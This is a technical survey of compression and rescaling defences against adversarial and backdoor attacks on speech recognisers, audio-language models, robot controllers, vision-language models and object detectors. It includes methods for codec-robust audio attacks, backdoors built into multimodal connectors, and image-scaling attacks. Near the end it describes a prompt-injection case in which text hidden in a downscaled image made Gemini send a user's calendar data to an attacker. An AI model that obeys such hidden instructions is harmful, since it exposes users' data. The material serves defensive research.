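Hussain and colleagues used four attacks on 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences. The first is a speech version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second hides its noise under louder sounds, and the third accounts for room echoes. The fourth adds the same noise to every recording and is meant only to make the transcript wrong.

They tested five kinds of copy. Down-sampling went to 6,000 samples per second and quantisation to 6 bits. Filtering turned down the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound:

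- The Mel method records how loud the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as people hear pitch, and throws away the exact timing of the waves within each band. It then estimates a waveform that fits.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) models the human vocal tract. It treats each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it, x(n) = Σ aₖ x(n − k) + e(n), where e(n) stands for the sound of the vocal cords. It keeps the 20 weights for each 25-millisecond window, which has 400 samples, and replaces e(n) with random noise.

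The table shows the percentage of ordinary and adversarial recordings that the detector sorted correctly.

| Copy | Carlini-Wagner | Hidden noise | Room echoes | Same noise for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down-sampling | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| Quantisation | 98.5 | 99 | 95 | 88 |
| Filtering | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Mel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| LPC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |

The first three attacks are designed to produce a command such as "hey google", which usually has little in common with what the person said. When the attack fails on the reduced-fidelity copy, the transcript changes almost completely. The fourth attack produces a damaged version of the true sentence, so the change is smaller and harder to detect.

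These figures are better than almost any for colour pictures, but the test was small. Even if there were no false alarms in 100 clips, the true rate could still be about 3%, which is high for a voice assistant that people use all day. The check adds a modest delay. Making a copy took less than 0.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 seconds or more to transcribe a clip, and the two transcriptions can run in parallel.

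### Which copies held against an adaptive attacker

The adaptive attacker looks for a change δ that makes both recordings produce the target sentence τ, by minimising

ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ)

where ℓ is the recogniser's error measured against the target. No sample may change by more than a set limit, and each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit by a fifth and continues. BPDA with the identity function was enough against quantisation and filtering. For the other three, Hussain and colleagues wrote versions of the transformation that gradients can pass through.

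The table gives the average size of the largest change to any sample and its loudness relative to the speech. For comparison, the background noise of a quiet room is about 31 decibels quieter than a person talking. Guessing scores an AUROC of 0.5.

| Copy | Largest change | Loudness | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81 | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
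| Down-sampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| LPC | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 |
| Mel | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

Down-sampling, quantisation and filtering all failed at noise levels below that of a quiet room. With quantisation, the two transcripts of an adversarial recording usually matched more closely than those of an ordinary one. The two rebuilding methods failed only when the noise was clearly audible, at more than six times the change that defeated down-sampling.

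Hussain and colleagues suggest this is because the summaries keep features that matter to human hearing or speech. To survive, an attack would have to change those features, and people would notice. That is plausible, but the attack may also have been weak, and a better one might need less noise. BPDA with the identity function did not work on either method, and the Mel method estimates its waveform over many rounds, which could make even the exact gradients hard to use.

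The garbled commands of 2016 would be an interesting test of the Mel copy. Their makers also reduced speech to a summary and rebuilt it, so the commands might survive the Mel copy too. WaveGuard tested four attacks, none of which used commands of this kind.

### Newer recognisers

WaveGuard's adaptive tests used DeepSpeech, a recogniser now long out of date. Most newer tests use Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, or audio-language models, which take a recording and answer in text. Most newer tests also go back to using the copy in place of the original recording. *PhantomSound* (2023) had already found that down-sampling, quantisation and filtering did not protect four commercial speech services from its attack.

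Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, used WaveGuard to clean the input to Whisper and measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. WaveGuard lowered it from 61.06% to 15.47% against PGD, but only from 75.43% to 57.03% against their own attack. That attack changes a summary of the speech and generates a new recording from it, so WaveGuard has no separate layer of noise to remove. The attack kept the error rate this high without being adapted to the defence.

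Neural codecs, which compress sound with neural networks, looked like a stronger defence. In *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) put several of them in front of Whisper and attacked the combined system with BPDA and EOT. At the larger of two attack budgets in their first adaptive test, the word error rate was 16% with the neural codec DAC, 55% with ordinary Opus compression and 107% with MP3 (extra words can push the rate above 100%).

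But at half that budget, the adaptive attack on DAC caused an error rate of 8.70%, while an attack that ignored the codec caused 26.91%, a sign that the adaptive attack's gradients were misleading. When Prescott and colleagues later replaced the codec's rounding with a smooth version in the attack, the error rates rose substantially and the advantage of medium compression largely disappeared.

### Attacks that survive compression

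Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made a noise that caused the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio to output "Hey Qwen" every time. Changing the sampling rate by 20% didn't stop the attack, but changing it by 40% did. EnCodec, a neural codec, stopped it completely at 12 kilobits per second (kbps) and below. The researchers expected that an attacker who knew about these defences could get past them, but did not test this.

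Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, did. Their attack, CodecAttack, starts with an ordinary recording, such as a customer asking a bank for a balance, and aims for a chosen output, such as confirmation of a transfer. It works as follows:

1. Turn the recording into EnCodec's internal code.
2. Change the code slightly and turn it back into sound.
3. On every other step after a warm-up, compress the sound with Opus at a random bitrate between 16 and 128 kbps.
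4. Run the model and adjust the code to make the target text more likely, treating Opus as the identity function in the backward pass.

The table shows how often Qwen2-Audio produced the target text for 50 banking requests. The second attack had the same training and about the same amount of noise, but changed the samples directly.

| Compression | CodecAttack | Attack on the samples |
|---|---|---|
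| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% |

EnCodec's decoder produces very little sound above 4,000 Hz, so changes to its code end up at lower frequencies, which other codecs also preserve. CodecAttack put 88.4% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, compared with 70.1% for the attack on the samples.

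Roh and colleagues report an average success rate of 85.5% across three models with Opus at moderate bitrates, but Audio Flamingo 3 gave the target text for only 40% to 48% of the banking requests at 64 kbps and above. AAC stopped nearly all the attacks on banking requests for two of the models, but the attacker had not trained for AAC, so this is a static result.

The changes are also clearly audible. In the comparison above, they had about a quarter of the recording's power, and on a sample of 19 music clips they had slightly more power than the music. Roh and colleagues describe the speech as still highly intelligible and the music as similar to its genre, which is a much weaker condition than sounding like the original. *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio* (2026) reports a similarly persistent attack on a model that classifies sounds. The attack still succeeded about 74% of the time after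 the audio was down-sampled to 8,000 samples per second and converted back to its original rate.

Roh and colleagues did not test a detector that compares outputs, but their figures give some idea of how well one would work. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the banking attack succeeded for 82% of uncompressed recordings and 36% of those compressed with Opus at 16 kbps. So for at least 46% of the recordings, the target text appeared in the answer to the original but not to the copy. At 128 kbps, the success rate was still 82%, so a milder copy would probably have exposed few attacks or none. Heavy compression could also change the model's answers to ordinary recordings, and a character error rate would count even a harmless rewording as disagreement.

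## Tests on multimodal models, robot controllers and models with hidden triggers

An attacker can also attack a robot through its camera. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures, a written instruction and the robot's current joint positions, and returns the robot's next few movements. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked two such models, π0 and π0.5, with a small pattern on the robot's gripper, and tested whether JPEG compression would stop the attack.

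### A patch on a robot's gripper

π0 starts from random numbers and turns them into planned movements in ten steps. If A is the current list of numbers and o is everything the robot observes, each step is

new A = A + (1/10) · v(A, o)

where v is the direction that the model calculates. The patch acts through o. Tae and Lee chose its pixels to push the first direction as far as possible from its normal value, and the error then carries over into the other nine steps.

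The patch covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 picture, or about 2% of it. Pixels in the patch can take any value, so the attack resembles an L0 attack more than the faint noise in most of the earlier JPEG tests. The attacker needs a copy of the model to design the patch, but the same patch works for every task.

The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks in four groups called Spatial, Goal, Object and Long. In one task, the robot has to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. Each group has ten tasks, and the robot tried each task ten times. Without a patch, π0 succeeded in 87% of the Long attempts and 97% or 98% of the others. Tae and Lee measured the attack by the share of this success that it destroyed:

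attack success rate = (success without patch − success with patch) / success without patch

On average, the patch cut π0's success rate by 99.8%, while a random pattern of the same size cut it by 3.7%. In five attempts examined closely, the robot closed its gripper after about 4 control steps instead of the usual 46 or so, long before it reached the bowl. The patch was pasted into the simulated camera picture, so the test leaves out the changes in light and angle that would affect a real sticker.

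### Compressing what the robot sees

Tae and Lee compressed the pictures at JPEG qualities of 95, 75, 50, 30 and 10. At 75 and above, the patch still succeeded 75% to 100% of the time on Spatial and Object and 38% to 94% on Goal. At about quality 50 and below, its success rate on these three groups was at most 12%. On Long, the rate levelled off at 16% to 21%, even at quality 10.

Part of what remained on Long may have little to do with the pattern, since the random patch also did the most harm there, at 8.8%, compared with at most 5.2% on the other groups.

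Both the attack and the protection against it take effect quite suddenly. When Tae and Lee limited how far the patch's pixels could move from a starting image, the attack succeeded at most 8.2% of the time with a limit of 0.05 and 97% of the time with a limit of 0.1. Compression may therefore only need to weaken the pattern below some threshold, without removing it.

Tae and Lee also tested an adaptive attacker, who included JPEG compression when designing the patch. At quality 50, this raised the attack success rate from 2% to 28.7%. (The 2% probably comes from one of the three easier groups, because Long alone would have brought the average across all four to about 4%.) They conclude that JPEG is a simple way to reduce the harm but not a general defence against adaptive attackers. That seems right. As with the earlier image defences, a better attack might succeed more than 28.7% of the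 time.

Normal task success stayed between 71% and 100% at all the quality settings. This shows that the robot still worked with compression, but the attack success rate doesn't include any harm that compression itself does. Suppose compression lowers normal success from 87% to 71%, and the patch then turns 20% of the remaining successes into failures. The robot would succeed only 57% of the time, although the attack success rate would be 20%.

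In these tests, the compressed picture replaced the original. A detector could instead compare the movements planned from each picture, but it would have to start both runs from the same random numbers, because otherwise the plans could differ even without an attack. The differences to detect are also fairly small. π0's movements differed from its normal ones by an average of 8.5% of the largest possible difference with the patch, and 3.6% with the random pattern.

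### When the flaw is in the model

The DRIFT patch exploits a weakness in models that nobody tampered with. The attacker has to search for such weaknesses, many of which depend on fine detail that compression disturbs.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the model in advance, often by altering some of its training data, so that it gives a chosen answer whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the tampering.

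The attacker chooses the trigger before the model learns it, so an attacker who expects compression can choose a pattern that survives it. The model then gives the same wrong answer for the original and the copy, and a check that looks for disagreement accepts the input. Three tests from 2026 show how much the check's success depends on the pattern.

### A fine checkerboard and a coarse one

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, used a trigger that makes every other pixel slightly brighter and the pixels in between slightly darker. For the pixel in row u and column v, the change is

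α · (−1)^(u + v)

with α set to 10/255 on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels in a natural picture tend to be similar, so a pattern in which all neighbours differ stands out to a network even when it is faint.

They added the trigger pattern to 20 of the 50,000 training pictures. All 20 already belonged to the class the attacker wanted the model to predict, so someone checking the labels would find no mistakes. The trained model gave that label to 95.72% of test pictures from other classes when they carried the trigger. It was still 94.55% accurate on ordinary pictures.

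The pattern is also about as fine as possible, so JPEG compression easily disrupts it. Yang and colleagues therefore made a coarser version out of 2 × 2 blocks. The table shows its success rate on CIFAR-10 at normal strength and with the strength doubled in the test pictures only.

| JPEG quality | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Fine trigger | Coarse trigger | Coarse trigger, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
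| 95 | 93.86% | 44.77% | 52.81% | 98.01% |
| 85 | 92.41% | 0.64% | 47.54% | 98.44% |
| 75 | 91.49% | 0.80% | 23.87% | 94.64% |
| 50 | 89.73% | 0.85% | 3.10% | 52.67% |

Compression at qualities from 50 to 85 kept the fine trigger's success rate below 1%, even at double strength. The coarse trigger reached 94.64% at quality 75, but this took 100 poisoned training pictures instead of 20 and a change of 20/255 in the test pictures. At normal strength, it worked 23.87% of the time. The coarse trigger is also weaker without compression, working 33.93% of the time with 20 poisoned pictures.

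On a set of larger photographs with 100 labels, the fine trigger worked on at most 0.21% of pictures at qualities from 50 to 85. The coarse trigger, at 1.5 times its normal strength, still worked on 67.86% of pictures at quality 50.

It is less clear whether the compression helped during training or when the trained model was used. In a related test that replaced each pixel with the average of a 5 × 5 window, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was still about 88%. A network that had never seen such blurred pictures would normally do much worse, so the researchers probably filtered the training pictures too. If they did the same with JPEG, compression may have kept the model from learning the fine trigger. The figures would then be weak evidence about the effect of compressing inputs to a model that already has a backdoor.

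Yang and colleagues also tested two detectors against the fine trigger. FREAK changes the strength of different frequencies in a picture and measures how the model's top score changes. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 49.05% of the pictures with the trigger and 13.86% of the ordinary ones. IBD-PSC instead changes the model, scaling up some of its internal values, and flags a picture if the model stays unusually confident. It flagged 2.7% of the pictures with the trigger and 5.15% of the ordinary ones, which is worse than flagging pictures at random.

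### A poisoned connector

Many multimodal models consist of separately trained parts. An encoder turns a picture or sound into a list of numbers, a small network called a connector converts those numbers into a form a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often download these parts from different sources.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, poisoned only the connector. They trained it to make the language model answer "This is a backdoor" when the connector's output fell within a small region. To use the backdoor, the attacker changes the pixels of any picture by up to 32/255, using gradients to move the connector's output into that region.

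The attack thus combines the two kinds. The flaw is in the model, but the attacker exploits it with an optimised perturbation, which may be as fragile as an ordinary adversarial example. A standard gradient attack on an untampered connector produced the same sentence for 81.5% of pictures, compared with 99.5% for the poisoned one.

The next table shows how often the attack worked on reduced-fidelity copies of the pictures. The adaptive attacker included the rounding or compression in the search and replaced the steps that block gradients with smooth substitutes.

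| Copy | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| 5-bit | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| 4-bit | 0% | 99.0% |
| JPEG 75 | 0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG 50 | 0% | 88.5% |
| JPEG 30 | 0% | 82.5% |

The rounding results make sense given the size of the perturbation. The values in a 6-bit copy are about 4 levels apart on the 0–255 scale, so rounding moves a pixel by at most about 2 levels, while the attacker can move it by up to 32. At 4 bits, rounding can move a pixel by more than 8 levels, which was enough to stop the static attack completely. Each of these copies lowered the model's score on a standard measure of caption quality by only 2% to 4%.

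The 4-bit copies gave no protection against the adaptive attacker, although a defender who saw only the static column might choose them. JPEG copies did slightly better against that attacker, and heavier compression helped a little more.

The figures for adaptive attacks are for a defence that replaces the picture with the copy. A detector that compares the model's answers to the two would be harder to evade, but Shin and Song's attack on JPEG shows that a single picture can fool a model both with and without compression.

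### A coloured square on an object

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels them. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) trained detectors with one of two backdoors. One backdoor makes the detector give an object that carries the trigger a label the attacker chose, and the other makes it leave the object out. The attacker controls the whole training process, which gives them more power than adding a few pictures to a data set would.

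The trigger is a plain blue square, which has hardly any fine detail to lose except at its edges. Without compression, both backdoors worked on about 97% to 99% of objects in a standard collection of everyday scenes. These figures are for the two kinds of detector that Dunnett and colleagues later tested with JPEG.

No quality setting tested greatly reduced the attack without seriously harming ordinary detection. The best setting against the mislabelling attack was quality 25, where the attack still worked on more than 60% of objects, even though the attackers had not planned for compression. The loss of accuracy from compression therefore outweighed the protection it gave.

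An object detector can draw two boxes with different labels around the same object, so the right label can return while the wrong one stays. Dunnett and colleagues separately measured how often the right label was present. At quality 25, it was present for fewer than 45% of the objects with the trigger, up from a few per cent in the uncompressed everyday scenes. A check that compared the boxes from the original and compressed images might detect some of these extra labels, but at this quality many ordinary objects would gain or lose boxes too.

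### Measuring when the answer changes

A trigger that survives one kind of damage may not survive another. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, built a detector called TeCo on this idea. It damages the picture in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. It then works as follows:

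1. Record the model's label for the original picture.
2. For each kind of damage, raise the severity from 1 to 5 and note the first level at which the label changes. If it never changes, note 6.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the 15 numbers.
4. Flag the picture if the result exceeds a threshold.

Here is a made-up example with five kinds of damage:

| Picture | Noise | Blur | JPEG | Fog | Contrast | Standard deviation |
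|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.49 |
| With trigger | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.23 |

A simple agreement check would show the label changing on some copies of both ordinary pictures and pictures with the trigger. TeCo measures how evenly those changes are spread across the kinds of damage. In the researchers' tests, a backdoored model lost accuracy on ordinary pictures at a similar rate under most kinds of damage. With the trigger present, some kinds of damage stopped the backdoor almost at once and others hardly affected it. The researchers suspect that the model learns the trigger as a shortcut, which works only while that one pattern stays readable.

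The detector needs only the model's labels, not its probabilities or inner workings, but it needs up to 75 runs for each picture in addition to the original one. Stopping at a lower maximum severity saves time but usually loses some accuracy.

TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 (random guessing scores 0.5) across seven backdoor attacks, five data sets and four kinds of network. Its worst result was 0.682, for a small visible patch on CIFAR-10 images.

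AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, but a detector in use needs one. With the threshold fixed at 1 for every attack and model, TeCo sorted about 79% of pictures correctly. With one type of network on one data set, it sorted only 65% correctly. A defender with some pictures known to be clean could choose a better threshold, but TeCo's main attraction is that it doesn't require such pictures.

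Because TeCo uses the standard deviation, it would also pass pictures with the most durable or most delicate triggers. If a trigger survived all 15 kinds of damage, TeCo would record fifteen 6s, which have a standard deviation of 0. If every kind of damage removed the trigger at severity 1, the standard deviation would also be 0.

Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the model to respond to damaged inputs the same way whether or not they contain the trigger. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for three attacks, using the training setting that lowered TeCo's AUROC the most.

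| Trigger | AUROC, before and after | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.911 → 0.576 | 91.5% → 51.1% | 95.0% → 73.9% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole picture | 0.939 → 0.859 | 92.9% → 80.2% | 98.9% → 94.4% |
| Faint pattern, different for each picture | 0.868 → 0.591 | 92.7% → 89.8% | 97.2% → 91.7% |

They conclude that an attacker can partly avoid TeCo but weakens the attack by doing so. This is true of the small patch, which ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, but much less true of the faint pattern, where the attacker lost 3 points of accuracy and 5.5 points of attack success and brought TeCo close to guessing. The same adaptive attack failed on two other data sets, where TeCo still scored 0.91.

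Other detectors look for predictions that change too little when the picture is altered. STRIP blends the suspicious picture with various clean ones and flags it if the prediction hardly varies, because a strong trigger should decide the answer whatever else is in the picture. In the TeCo tests, STRIP's average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.89, depending on the data and the network. Against one attack that makes a different trigger for each picture, STRIP usually scored well below 0.5, which means predictions varied more for pictures with the trigger than for ordinary ones. TRACE, which Dunnett and colleagues describe but did not test, applies the same idea to object detectors. It changes the background heavily and looks for objects whose confidence scores barely move.

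### Comparing a vision-language model's answers

*VALD*, the defence that combines a vision-language model's answers to altered copies of a picture, first uses those copies to decide whether the picture looks suspicious. It makes ten copies using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and checks them in two stages.

The first stage uses only the model's image encoder, running the original and the copies through it and measuring how similar the resulting lists of numbers are. If the average similarity is high enough, the model answers the question from the original picture as usual. The threshold is set using only clean pictures, and about 95% of them pass.

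The remaining pictures go to the second stage, where the model captions the original and all ten copies. Another small model turns each caption into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The detector then scores each caption's similarity to all the others and compares these sets of scores in pairs using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which VisionGuard uses for label probabilities. If any pair differs too much, the detector flags the picture, and a larger language model writes a final caption from the eleven captions.

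The researchers tested this on 1,000 photographs, with three attacks that make a model describe something else:

| Model | False positive rate | Detection rate, by attack |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4.0% | 99.1–99.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 7.0% | 91.2–98.7% |

These false positive rates are lower than the rates at which answers changed when Jung and colleagues slightly shifted the exposure of ordinary pictures. The tests used different models and tasks, but one reason is probably that this detector tolerates small differences, up to a limit set on clean pictures, and doesn't require identical answers. It also clears most clean pictures before the model gives any answers, and comparing captions clears only about another 1%.

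A false alarm delays the response but doesn't block the user. A picture that passes the first stage takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without a defence, while one that goes through every stage takes 22.9 seconds. The final captions for clean pictures were as close to human descriptions as the undefended model's captions.

One of the three attacks uses random crops in designing its perturbation, so it gives some idea of what happens when an attacker plans for a transformation. The researchers scored LLaVA's captions by their similarity in meaning to human ones. Captions of clean pictures scored 0.722, and this attack lowered the score to 0.360. Using only crops as the defence gave 0.359, so it recovered nothing, while using only blur restored the score to 0.707. The mixture of all four transformations scored 0.673. It did worse than blur because some of its copies still carried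 the attack, but a defender wouldn't know in advance which transformation the attacker had planned for. An attacker who expected the mixture could average over random draws of all four, as the EOT attacks on random transformations did, but the tests of *VALD* don't cover that case.

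## How scaling and compression can help an attacker

The defences described so far make a reduced-fidelity copy of an input to protect the model. But many systems already shrink or compress every picture, to save computing power or because the model accepts only one size, and attackers can exploit this. In an image-scaling attack, a picture shows one thing at full size and something else after the system shrinks it.

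### One pixel in sixteen

The simplest way to shrink a picture is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies one pixel from each region and ignores the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early description of the attack, gives the example of shrinking a 4 × 4 picture to 2 × 2. The algorithm reads 4 of the 16 pixels, so the attacker can put anything in the other 12 without affecting the result.

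When the algorithm shrinks a picture by a factor of 4 in each direction, it reads only 1 pixel in 16. An 896 × 896 photograph of a sheep has 802,816 pixels, and a 224 × 224 copy uses 50,176 of them. If an attacker replaces only those pixels with a picture of a wolf, the copy shows only the wolf, while nearly 94% of the full-size photograph is unchanged.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) automated the attack and extended it to algorithms that blend several pixels. The method looks for the smallest change to the sheep picture that makes the shrunken version match the wolf picture almost exactly. The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the final size, but nothing about the model. The model receives a picture of a wolf and correctly classifies it, so adversarial training wouldn't help.

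Xiao and colleagues found that nearly all the default scaling functions in three popular machine-learning frameworks were vulnerable. They also attacked four commercial image-recognition services, after working out the hidden scaling settings from the services' answers to test pictures. They hid the same image of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as their top answer for all of them. Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and started work on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

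An attacker can also use scaling to tamper with training data, as *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes. Someone checking the full-size pictures sees nothing wrong, but the model trains on the shrunken versions, which can contain a backdoor trigger.

### Scaling methods that read every pixel

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to a mismatch between two numbers. A scaling algorithm calculates each new pixel from a small window of old ones, then moves the window along. If the window is σ pixels wide and the picture shrinks by a factor of β in each direction, the share of pixels that the algorithm reads is at most

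(σ / β)²

For β = 4, this gives 1/16 for nearest-neighbour scaling, where σ is 1, and 1/4 for bilinear scaling, where σ is usually 2. Bicubic scaling usually has a σ of 4, so it can read every pixel at this size. But the attacker can upload a larger picture, and at β = 8, bicubic scaling also reads at most a quarter of the pixels.

The solution is to widen the window as β grows. Of the three imaging libraries that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the window fixed for these methods, while Pillow widened it for everything except nearest-neighbour scaling. All three also offered area scaling, which averages every pixel in a block with equal weight.

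Suppose 15 pixels in a 4 × 4 block have a brightness of 200, and an attacker has set the one that nearest-neighbour scaling reads to 0:

| Method | Brightness in the copy |
|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 0 |
| Area scaling | 187.5 |
| Median of the other 15 pixels | 200 |

To bring the area average down to 100, the attacker would have to set 8 of the 16 pixels to 0, which would ruin the visible picture. This fits the tests, in which one attack designed for area scaling had to change around half of the pixels in most pictures and 28% in the easiest ones. The attack always produced the hidden picture in the copy but never kept it hidden at full size.

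Quiring and colleagues also showed attacked pictures to 36 people. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the hidden picture once β was above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, participants always noticed it. When the researchers adapted the attack to change fewer pixels, it failed on all 120 pictures with Pillow's bilinear scaling and worked on only one with bicubic, where it left obvious traces.

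For systems that have to keep a vulnerable algorithm, they propose a median filter that changes only the pixels the algorithm will read. It replaces each of these pixels with the median of the neighbours that the algorithm won't read. The filter restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attacked pictures and left the prediction unchanged for about 99% of ordinary ones. Attackers who knew about the filter had to change roughly 40% of the pixels in each window before they made much progress, and people could see the damage.

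Few defences against altered inputs have held up this well against adaptive attackers. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of scaling, which people can analyse completely, unlike a neural network. But their defences assume that the attack depends on a small set of pixels.

### Comparing a picture with its scaled copy

A system can also look for the attack by checking how much scaling changes a picture. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) shrinks the picture, enlarges it back to its original size and measures how far the result differs from the original.

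In the block above, nearest-neighbour scaling keeps only the 0. Enlarging the copy gives 16 pixels of 0, and 15 of them differ from the original by 200. The mean squared error is 15/16 × 200², or 37,500. In an ordinary block where every pixel is close to 200, the error is close to 0.

This check compares the pictures themselves, so unlike feature squeezing, it doesn't need to run the model. Decamouflage combines it with two other tests. One applies a minimum filter, which replaces each small group of pixels with its darkest value and tends to reveal the hidden picture. The other checks the picture's frequencies for traces of the hidden pixels.

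Kim and colleagues chose their thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested the detector on another. It was 99.9% accurate when they knew the attack algorithm in advance, missing 0.2% of attacks and raising no false alarms. When they didn't know the algorithm, it was 99.8% accurate, missing 0.3% of attacks and flagging 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The check took less than 174 milliseconds on an ordinary computer.

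These rates are far better than those for feature squeezing on photographs, probably because a hidden wolf changes the copy much more than a faint perturbation does. The rates come from attacks made with Xiao and colleagues' original code, which doesn't account for the detector. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) later found that detectors can reliably catch attacks on the whole picture even when the attacker adapts. It also reports strong detection when the attacker changes only small parts of the picture.

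A feature-squeezing detector has to receive the picture before the system shrinks it. Otherwise, it would compare the model's outputs for a picture of a wolf and a slightly coarser copy, and find no disagreement.

The two groups disagree about whether to detect attacks or prevent them. Quiring and colleagues prefer prevention, because a system that detects attacks still has to decide what to do with the rejected pictures. Kim and colleagues object that new scaling algorithms may not work with existing software and that repairing pixels lowers picture quality. The objection about quality looks weak for the median filter, which rarely changed the prediction for an ordinary picture.

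### Hidden instructions in AI products

When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the prevention work in August 2020, Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said no real attacks had been reported. By 2025, many AI products could read text in pictures and act on it, so hiding instructions in an image had become more useful to attackers than hiding another picture.

In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions when shrunk. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

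The attack worked on these products:

- Google's Gemini command-line tool, web interface and programming interface
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, when it used a Gemini model
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

In the main demonstration, a user gave a picture to the Gemini command-line tool. The hidden text was an instruction to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The model did this through Zapier, a service that connects apps. Trail of Bits had used Zapier's default configuration, which set the Gemini tool to approve such actions without asking the user.

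The attack relied on both the scaling and the automatic approval. Many newer models don't need pictures of a fixed size, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. The user typically doesn't see the smaller picture. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one, and the command-line tool showed no preview.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploaded pictures instead of shrinking them. If a system has to change a picture, it should show the user the exact version the model will receive, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The firm considers general protection against prompt injection even more important. In particular, text in a picture shouldn't be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it.

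According to AllMind AI, a market-news site, Google acknowledged the research but said that the risk arises only if a user has manually turned off safeguards, so it isn't a flaw in the default product. If this second-hand account is accurate, Google and Trail of Bits may be talking about different defaults, since the automatic approval came from Zapier's configuration, not Gemini's. Google's answer also covers only data theft. A confirmation step would let the user stop the email, but the model would still read text that the user couldn't see.

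A later talk at Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extended the idea to other kinds of image processing and to the changes that systems make to audio.

### Letters made of texture

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) used a program that adjusted the hidden content in response to the model's answers. Using only 20 pictures, they report success rates of 87% and 91% against Gemini 2.5 Flash with two search methods, though their abstract gives 84.5%. They call the changes imperceptible, but the average distances they report imply that each pixel value typically changed by about 18 to 22 levels on the 0–255 scale, which people could well notice. They suggest comparing a picture at several sizes as a defence but did not test this.

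In a larger study from November 2026, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues did test such a check. They used an image generator to make textured scenes, such as leaves or woven cloth, with words worked into the pattern. They counted an attack as successful if a model did not report the words at 512 × 512 pixels but reported them after the picture was shrunk. The table shows the average over 300 pictures and four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

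| Size after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The attack works well only at 64 × 64 pixels, which is smaller than the images most models would normally receive. Zhao and colleagues describe that size as a stress test and don't claim that deployed models shrink pictures so far.

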